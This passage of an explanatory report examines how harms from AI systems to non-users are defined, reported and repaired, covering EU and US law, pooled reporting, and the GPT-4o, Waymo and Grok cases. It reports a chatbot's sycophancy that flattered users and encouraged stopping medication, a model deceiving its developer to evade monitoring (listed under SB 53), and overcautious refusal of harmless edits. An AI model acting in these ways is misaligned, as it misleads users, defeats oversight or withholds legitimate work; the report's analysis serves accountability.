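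A complaint must also allege a breach of the Act, and harm alone is not a breach. This is now less of an obstacle for sexualised images, because a ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026. If Grok altered a photo of a woman in Lyon to undress her, she could now cite the ban, though she might still have to argue that it covers a general chatbot.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws about much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident that count:

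- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
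- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law also lets members of the public, including non-users, report such incidents to the state, but very few non-users will ever have one to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, had recommended a broader approach, with systems for reporting adverse events so that officials could learn about harms that arise in practice.

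New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Harms that the definitions leave out

The following table applies each definition to four non-users, assuming that each event happened where the law applies.

| Case | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
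|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, wrongly arrested after a face match | Yes | If it breached a law protecting fundamental rights | No |
| Jess Asato, depicted by Grok | Yes | If it breached a law protecting fundamental rights | No |
| Elaine Herzberg, killed by a self-driving test car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arup, defrauded through a faked video call | Yes | Doubtful, unless lost money counts as harm to property | No |

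Even a case that fits the European definition may not trigger a report under Article 73. Image generators are not on the Act's high-risk list, and separate EU laws govern the safety of cars. Of the four cases, only an arrest like Williams's is likely to lead to such a report, and not before December 2027.

The European definition also combines the question of whether harm occurred with the question of whether anyone broke the law, which the American military keeps separate. A death counts as a serious incident whether or not anyone broke the law, but harm to someone's rights counts only if it is an "infringement of obligations" under EU law. A company must therefore judge whether something illegal happened before it knows whether to report a wrongful arrest, and its lawyers will have reasons to doubt that it did. The definition also excludes near misses and many lesser harms, such as a false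 accusation that ends a friendship.

### What Robert Williams could have done

Williams learned that software had contributed to his arrest because a detective questioning him said the computer must have got it wrong. Without that comment, he might have blamed the arrest on a mistaken witness.

The arrested man would have found it awkward to complain to the software company, since its customer was the police. The AI Incident Database includes his arrest only because the press reported it.

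In June 2024, more than four years after Williams's arrest, Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Richards and colleagues found a response about Detroit's changes attached to two incidents in the database. The response came after three false arrests and still stressed the technology's benefits. Williams had free help from the American Civil Liberties Union, which most people in his position don't get.

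If French police arrested him today in the same way, he could file an Article 85 complaint, but he would struggle to name a rule they had broken. The Act already bans some uses of face recognition, including most live scanning of public places by police, but it doesn't ban comparing a still from a shop's camera with a database of licence photos after a theft. The Omnibus postponed the stricter requirements for systems that do this. He could still sue or go to the data protection authority.

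From December 2027, the software company would have to report his arrest if it breached a law that protects fundamental rights. Article 86 would also entitle him to a clear explanation from the police of the system's role in their decision, unless EU or national law made an exception. He could then confirm that role, which he now has to learn about from a careless remark.

### Where the comparison with war weakens

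People know when a bomb has hit their house, but a job applicant whom a program ranked low usually gets the same rejection email as one whose application a manager read. Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation, but she first has to suspect that a program was involved. The Act will require employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but this duty is also postponed until December 2027. Until it applies, many applicants with good reason to complain won't know that such a system was used.

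AI can also do a little harm to a very large number of people. If a chatbot wrote a billion replies a day and one in ten million falsely accused a real person of a crime, it would defame 100 people a day. Most of them would never see the reply, and no single case would make the news. Some harms may not be visible in any individual. Paeth and colleagues give the example of content recommendation systems, which may reinforce inequality across a society even though no one can point to an injury.

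Finally, AI incidents can be harder to delimit than air strikes, which happen at one time and place and leave physical evidence such as craters. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. It is also unclear whether to count one incident or thousands. The database's editors have proposed grouping "variants", which are events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, under one known incident.

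A developer's log can record the exact request, the reply and the model version, which is far more than anyone can learn from a bomb fragment. But the log belongs to the company, which may delete it after a few weeks, and a neighbour can't photograph it as they could a fragment. A watermark is more like a fragment, because anyone who finds a watermarked image may be able to trace it to the model that made it. Of the 11 frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly described a way to trace outputs like this.

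Wei and Heim describe how reports of pesticide harm in the United States come from doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres as well as from the people who handle the chemicals. A farm worker's child with a headache may not know that a neighbour has been spraying, but a doctor who sees five such children in a week can recognise the pattern. Trade unions, discrimination lawyers, school counsellors and public defenders might play a similar role for AI, because they each see many people with the same kind of problem.

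### Pooling reports about one system

Aggregated individual reporting is an attempt to make the doctor's insight systematic. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work. An administrator chooses one system to evaluate and decides who counts as affected by it. Those people report experiences they think were harmful. The administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns in the system's behaviour, and acts if a pattern meets a condition. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider.

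With this mechanism, unlike an incident database, every report concerns the same system, so the reports can reveal something about how it behaves, and the administrator has a planned response to a bad result. Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

In one example, a non-profit collects reports from people who applied to a bank for loans. Each report contains the applicant's demographic details and a claim of possible discrimination. If one group reports far more harm than its size would suggest, the non-profit gathers evidence for a legal case.

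The same approach could help the rejected job applicants. Suppose 10 percent of an employer's applicants are over 55, and 100 rejected applicants send in reports. If the screening program treats all ages alike and people of all ages are equally likely to report, about 10 of the reports should come from applicants over 55, and the chance of 25 or more coming from them is less than 1 in 50,000. If 25 did report, none of them could show from their own case that their rejection was unfair, but together they would have a strong reason to demand the employer's records.

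The weak point is the assumption about who reports. If older applicants are twice as likely to complain, perhaps because they already suspect age discrimination, a fair program would still produce about 18 reports from them, and 25 or more by chance roughly one time in 20. An earlier method by Dai and colleagues deals with this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can differ between groups and requiring a pattern too strong for any difference within that limit to explain.

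Frequent checks also increase the risk of a false alarm, because an administrator who looks at the figures every week has 52 chances a year to mistake a random cluster for discrimination. The method therefore uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check so that the total risk stays below a chosen level, however many times the administrator looks.

Pooling reports can reveal which groups face a higher risk, as American vaccine monitoring shows. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in some vaccinated patients. Researchers later analysed the national database of reported side effects and found that the higher risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think their method could have identified this group sooner.

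Dai and colleagues contrast the vaccine database with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned. The company must respond to the complainant. Academics had found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that had resulted from them. A channel for reporting AI harms would need to get each person a reply, as the bureau does, and also have its reports searched for patterns, as happens with the vaccine database.

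### How far pooling reaches beyond users

Dai and colleagues say the mechanism is for people "who interact with" a system. Their four examples are vaccine recipients, loan applicants, healthcare workers who use an AI note-taking tool, and ChatGPT users. Only the loan applicants are clearly non-users. The note-taking example leaves out the patients, whose medical records would contain the tool's mistakes.

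But the design can be broader. Dai and colleagues list users' friends and relatives, and non-users such as patients, as options for the affected population. In one of their sample reports, someone says a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks, which the partner might never have complained about.

A woman depicted in a fake image is harder to include because nobody can list in advance everyone an image generator will affect. The administrator would have to accept reports from anyone. It could still count the reports and see whether they rose after an update, but it could not calculate what share of affected people had reported.

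Pooling also can't make up for reports that nobody sends. People may not know that the channel exists or may find it too much trouble to use, and organised groups may flood it with false claims. A company that runs its own channel may keep the findings to itself, while outsiders often run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that let delivery workers check whether Uber was underpaying them, no longer exists. And if applicants don't know that a program rejected them, they won't report it, however many of them there are. An auditor who can test the program directly, or inspect a random sample of its decisions, would help them more than a reporting channel would.

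### Flaw disclosure and a form with room for non-users

Flaw disclosure, a practice borrowed from computer security, starts from the defect rather than the victim. Someone who finds a way to make a model misbehave tells the developer, ideally with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and the developer fixes it. One good report may be enough, and the flaw can be fixed before it harms anyone. Dai and colleagues would use many of the same components in their own mechanism, but they point out that bug bounties usually handle reports one at a time and don't look for patterns.

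Most non-users can't be expected to reproduce the problem. Asato had the pictures but not the prompts, and Williams could not have run the face search again. Researchers could do it for them. If a victim's report describes the output, a tester may be able to find the kind of request that produces it and report that to the developer as a flaw.

Sidhu and colleagues' draft form for reporting AI incidents to an outside body comes closer to what non-users need. It accepts reports from third parties as well as developers, deployers and users. It asks separately for the number of users and non-users affected, and lets the reporter mark each figure as known, estimated or unknown. A company filling in this form after the Grok scandal would have had to estimate how many people were in the pictures or leave a visible blank.

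But the form also requires the reporter's full name and the model's name and version. Having to give a name could deter the victim of a sexualised image, and few victims could identify the model or its version. The US military starts work on a report of civilian harm with much less information. An AI form could ask only when and where the person came across the output or decision, how it harmed them, and why they think AI was involved, along with a copy of any evidence they have. The body that receives the report would then be responsible for finding the model's name and version.

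## How a verified report can change an AI system

Once investigators have confirmed that an AI system harmed somebody, the developer still has to find out why and stop it from happening again. The person harmed usually can't help much, because she knows what the system did to her but not whether the cause was the model, the data it draws on, a filter that somebody switched off or the way a customer used the product.

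### From confirmed harm to a repair

Suppose a phone app edits photographs according to typed instructions. A woman finds a fake nude picture of herself in her colleagues' group chat, made from the staff photo on her employer's website. She reports it, and investigators confirm that the app produced it. The developer should then take seven steps.

1. Preserve the logs. The company should suspend any routine deletion when the report arrives, without waiting for confirmation. Sidhu and colleagues would keep technical records, such as what the user asked for, and also organisational ones, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the company had documented.
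2. Identify the version. The app may have used several models in the same month, and the company may have been testing a new one on some of its users. Engineers also need the hidden instructions and filters that were running with the model.
3. Reproduce the failure. Image models give varied results, so a single attempt proves little. If the app undresses people in 4 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see nothing, while one who tries 100 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers should use synthetic faces or photographs of adults who have agreed to this.
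4. Find the faulty part by changing one component at a time.
5. Choose a repair, and test it before release.
6. Add the case to a permanent test set, along with variations on it, and run the set on every later version. Engineers should keep these tests out of the training data, or the model may learn the particular examples without learning to avoid the harm.
7. Check after release whether the harm has stopped, and tell the people who reported it what changed.

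The fourth step determines whether the repair can work. If the app undresses someone after the instruction "make it look like summer", the model is at fault. If the model's filter would have blocked the request but a business customer had turned it off, retraining would waste weeks. Retraining also can't fix a wrong entry in a database the system uses, such as the one that listed the school in Minab as a military site. A product that readily carries out a harmful request has a fault of its own, though companies may be tempted to blame misuse whenever a user made such a request.

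Automated monitoring is not enough for the last step. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. These incidents were operational failures that the companies had good reason to look for, and monitors probably miss a larger share of harm to non-users.

Publishing the repair matters too. Dai and colleagues describe a 2020–2021 Mozilla project in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for leading people to these videos, especially people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so it is hard to tell whether the reports did any good.

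### Choosing a repair

The speeds in this table are rough and assume that engineers already know the cause.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests or outputs | Hours to days | Only what the filter recognises | Blocks some harmless uses and leaves the model's abilities intact |
| Corrected data source | Minutes to days | Every system that reads that source | Few, but copies elsewhere stay wrong |
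| Changed threshold | Hours to days | Every decision based on the score | Reduces one kind of error and increases another |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every product that uses the new model | Can alter unrelated behaviour |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements and restores old faults |
| Recall | Days to months | Every copy the company can reach | May leave users without the product |

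Developers can combine a quick repair with a lasting one. The photo app's developer could switch off edits to clothing the same day, build a filter over the following week, and then retrain the model so that the app no longer needs the filter. If the developer had published the model's weights, none of these changes would affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Raising the match threshold in face recognition software can look more successful than it is. The software scores each possible match, and the threshold determines which matches the police see. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 searches, raising it might cut false matches from 40 to 10, but also correct ones from 300 to 240. The remaining errors may fall mostly on a few groups. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that misidentification rates were up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men.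 They also point out that NIST, the US standards agency, regularly tested face recognition for years before 2019 without measuring such differences. Reporting only the average error on a permanent test set would repeat that mistake.

### How ratings can teach harm

A repair may not last if the next round of training rewards the same behaviour. Suppose the photo app's developer trains its model on users' ratings, which run from 0 to 1. The man who asked for the naked picture of his colleague rated it 0.9 and would have rated a refusal 0.3. Training on these ratings alone pushes the model towards making the picture.

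The developer can subtract a penalty for harm to other people:

score = rating − λ × *p*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that an output harms a third party, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives to that harm. A refusal harms nobody in this example, so it still scores 0.3. The picture scores 0.9 − λ*p*, which is lower than the refusal's score only if λ*p* is greater than 0.6.

λ has to be above 0.75 if the developer's software correctly rates the picture as 80 percent likely to harm someone, but above 12 if the software misses the harm and rates it at 5 percent.

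A very large λ can make the app refuse harmless requests. With these ratings, training favours a refusal whenever *p* is above 0.6/λ, which is 30 percent if λ is 2 but only 5 percent if λ is 12. At 5 percent, the app might refuse to change the colour of a swimsuit in somebody's own holiday photo. A more accurate estimate of *p* would let the developer protect strangers without refusing so many harmless requests.

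### Who sets λ

In practice, the developer sets the weight λ through its mix of reward signals, instructions to raters and filters, usually without writing down a number. It has a commercial reason to keep λ low, because a user who gets a refusal may switch to a competitor, whereas the developer can't lose the woman in the picture as a customer because she never was one.

Staff who want a higher weight may be overruled. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. They also describe how Google dismissed members of its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

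The right λ depends on how each company scales its ratings, so a regulator could not sensibly set one value for all of them. It could instead require, for example, that no more than one in 10,000 requests to undress a real person succeed in independent tests. The developer would then have to meet that limit with some combination of λ, filters and other measures. People who have appeared in such images should help choose the tests, since they know which kinds do the most damage.

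For the worst harms, it seems wrong to weigh user satisfaction against the harm at all. A man's enjoyment of a fake nude of his colleague should not count in favour of making it, however highly he rates it. A fixed prohibition, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps, fits such cases better than a penalty.

The effective weight can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. If the photo app's developer starts counting user ratings twice, the gap between the picture and the refusal grows from 0.6 to 1.2, and a penalty of 0.8 is no longer enough.

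### ChatGPT in April 2025

Something similar happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

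OpenAI did not catch the new model's sycophancy before release. The model did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the favourable results.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users drew attention to the chatbot's behaviour by posting examples online. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories.

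By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

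OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over poor model behaviour even if user trials looked good.

The rollback was so quick partly because an earlier version was ready. Dai and colleagues also point out that sycophancy was unusually easy to publicise, since it seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. They contrast it with Reddit posts from about the same time about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not have been the only cause, and the rollback could not fully resolve them.

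### How many cases 30 reports represent

The photo app's developer needs to know how common the harm is before choosing between a small repair and a drastic one. Suppose investigators have confirmed 30 reports in a month. If 2 percent of victims send a report, and investigators manage to confirm 75 percent of the true reports, the estimated number of cases is:

30 / (0.02 × 0.75) = 2,000

In other words, 2,000 victims would send 40 reports, and investigators would confirm 30 of them.

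The 2 percent reporting rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Many victims never learn that a picture exists. The rate comes from guessing that one in ten victims finds out and that one in five of those reports it. A small error in either guess changes the result a lot.

| Share of victims who report | Estimated cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 |
| 3% | 1,333 |
| 4% | 1,000 |
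| 5% | 800 |

Chance adds more uncertainty. For a month with 30 confirmed reports, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run monthly average is 20 to 43. Even if the reporting rate were known to be exactly 2 percent, the estimate would range from about 1,350 to 2,850. Allowing for reporting rates of 1 to 5 percent widens that range to about 540 to 5,700. The confirmation rate matters less. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent lowers the central estimate from 2,500 to 1,667.

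The developer can get a better figure by checking its own outputs. Suppose the app made a million pictures that month, and reviewers find 40 sexualised images of real people in a random sample of 20,000. That also suggests 2,000 cases, with a range of about 1,430 to 2,720, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone reporting. The developer can also use it to work out what share of cases were reported, and apply that rate in later months. An outsider without access to the outputs could try the two-list estimate that researchers use for war deaths, if another organisation had collected its own reports.

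The developer shouldn't wait for a precise answer before acting, though. Even 540 such pictures in a month would justify switching off the feature while engineers work on a lasting fix.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arms. A six-year-old crossing in front of the bus is not a customer of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and is unlikely to file a complaint about one of its cars. But the Austin school district could report violations on the children's behalf because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

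Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could misclassify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

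Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. The regulator opened an inquiry on 17 October, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

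In December Waymo declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall put the repair on the official record.

The district's evidence was most valuable for showing that the repair might not have worked. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Four days later, the regulator asked Waymo whether it had done so, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*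 (Topka, 2025).

Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved in the five violations may not have received the update yet, so the violations don't prove Waymo wrong. To check, an investigator would need to know which software version each car was running at the time of its violation.

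There may also have been more than one fault. Waymo linked 12 citations, all from before 15 November, to the problem it had described, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation, but if any had a different cause, this repair would not have fixed it.

By mid-January the district's total had risen to 24, with five new violations in eight weeks. Thanksgiving and the winter holidays left only about five weeks of school in that period, so the rate had fallen from an average of 1.5 a week to about one. A fall of that size would happen by chance about one time in four.

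One of the January cases had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's predictions would not prevent this. Better training for assistants might, and so might a rule that the car stays stopped when its cameras detect a stop arm. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's view that human drivers set a low standard.

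Waymo and the district worked together on a remedy. In a statement to Fox 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said the two had collected data on different light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had materially improved since the software update.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the new software. Since Austin had recorded 19 violations by 20 November 2025, the regulator presumably knows of many later ones.

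Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If that is right, the harm may have stopped or become rare about four months after the company thought it had fixed the problem. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation. The number of illegal passes recorded by bus cameras, divided by the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus, would be better evidence.

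### Grok in January 2026

The alarm over Grok's sexualised images came mainly from people outside xAI: women in the pictures, politicians, campaigners and journalists. xAI limited the image tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, but neither change ended the harm.

Restricting the feature to paying users was an especially poor fix. Fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that three million sexualised images were made in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, so even a short delay affected many people. xAI could have withdrawn the feature until a new version passed its tests. Users would have temporarily lost some harmless edits, which seems minor by comparison.

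Preventing new images would also not remove the existing ones. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template for incident reports has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it. The date could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. For a woman whose picture is still circulating, the two could be years apart. A complete repair would therefore include finding and removing copies, at least on X, which belongs to the same group of companies as Grok.

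### False and coordinated reports

Once reports can change an AI system, some people will have a reason to fake them. A company might complain about a competitor's product, or a politician's supporters might report accurate answers about a scandal as defamation. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a product with bad reviews.

Feeding complaints straight into training as low ratings is the design most vulnerable to manipulation, because a few hundred accounts could teach a chatbot to avoid a true but inconvenient subject. The best protection is to let a report start an investigation but change the model only after confirming a failure. If a serious allegation can't wait, the developer can temporarily restrict a feature and set a short deadline for checking the evidence, so that false reports don't keep the feature switched off.

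When there are too many reports to check individually, investigators can check a random sample. Suppose 500 nearly identical complaints arrive overnight, and investigators confirm three out of 50. They can then estimate that about 30 of the 500 are true, though the number could be as low as six or as high as 80. Throwing out the batch would mean ignoring the people who filed those true reports. Identical wording isn't good evidence of fraud, since a trade union or a victims' group may give its members a template.

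Someone could also generate a harmful image of himself and then complain about it. He would not be a victim in the usual sense, but he would have found a real flaw. The developer should fix the flaw but leave his report out of the estimate of how many people the app has harmed.

### Overcorrection

A fix can stop the reported harm and create a new one that nobody is counting. Suppose the photo app's new filter catches 95 percent of the 2,000 harmful pictures and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other 998,000. It would stop 1,900 harmful pictures, miss 100, and block 9,980 harmless ones, about five for each harmful picture it stops.

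That tradeoff may be acceptable here, because a blocked edit delays a user by a few minutes, while a fake nude can harm a woman for years. It would be a bad tradeoff in an app that doctors use to examine photographs of skin diseases. Filters can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Raji and colleagues note that some moderation tools have censored the targets of online hate, because companies and regulators understood hate speech differently from the people who experience it.

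The best remedy is to pair each harmful example in the permanent test set with harmless ones that resemble it. For the photo app, these could include swimwear advertisements, pictures of breastfeeding and medical photographs, all of consenting adults. The developer should set limits for both kinds of error, allowing harmful examples and refusing harmless ones, and hold back any version that exceeds either limit. After release, it can review a random sample of refusals, because users rarely appeal.

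### People who rarely report

A developer that repairs the most-reported problems first will favour people who complain readily. Suppose investigators can confirm every true report, and they confirm 20 from a group that reports 5 percent of its cases and eight from a group that reports 1 percent. The estimated totals are 400 cases in the first group and 800 in the second, so the group with fewer reports was harmed twice as often.

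Statistical corrections like this help, and Dai and colleagues cite studies that estimate how reporting rates vary in city complaint systems and other channels. But a correction can't do much for a group that sends no reports, since zero divided by any reporting rate is still zero. The best remedy, as with job applicants who don't know that a program rejected them, is to check the system directly for each group instead of waiting for complaints. Austin's cameras worked this way, recording every car that illegally passed a bus, whether or not a child or parent noticed.

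### Reusing victims' evidence

A developer can use a victim's picture to confirm her report, test later versions of the model and train a filter to recognise similar images. Each use exposes the picture to more people and systems, and after training a model on it, the developer may be unable to remove its influence completely. Jess Asato asked the court to stop Grok from being trained on her data.

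Removing names does not solve the privacy problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. They also acknowledge that investigators need detailed logs, which conflicts with keeping as little personal data as possible.

The best remedy is to ask the victim to consent to each use separately, and to handle her case just as quickly if she agrees only to the investigation. Engineers can then recreate the failure with a synthetic face and put that version in the permanent test set. To find copies of the original picture, the developer can store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture that also matches slightly altered versions. The developer can delete the picture once the investigation and any legal case are over.
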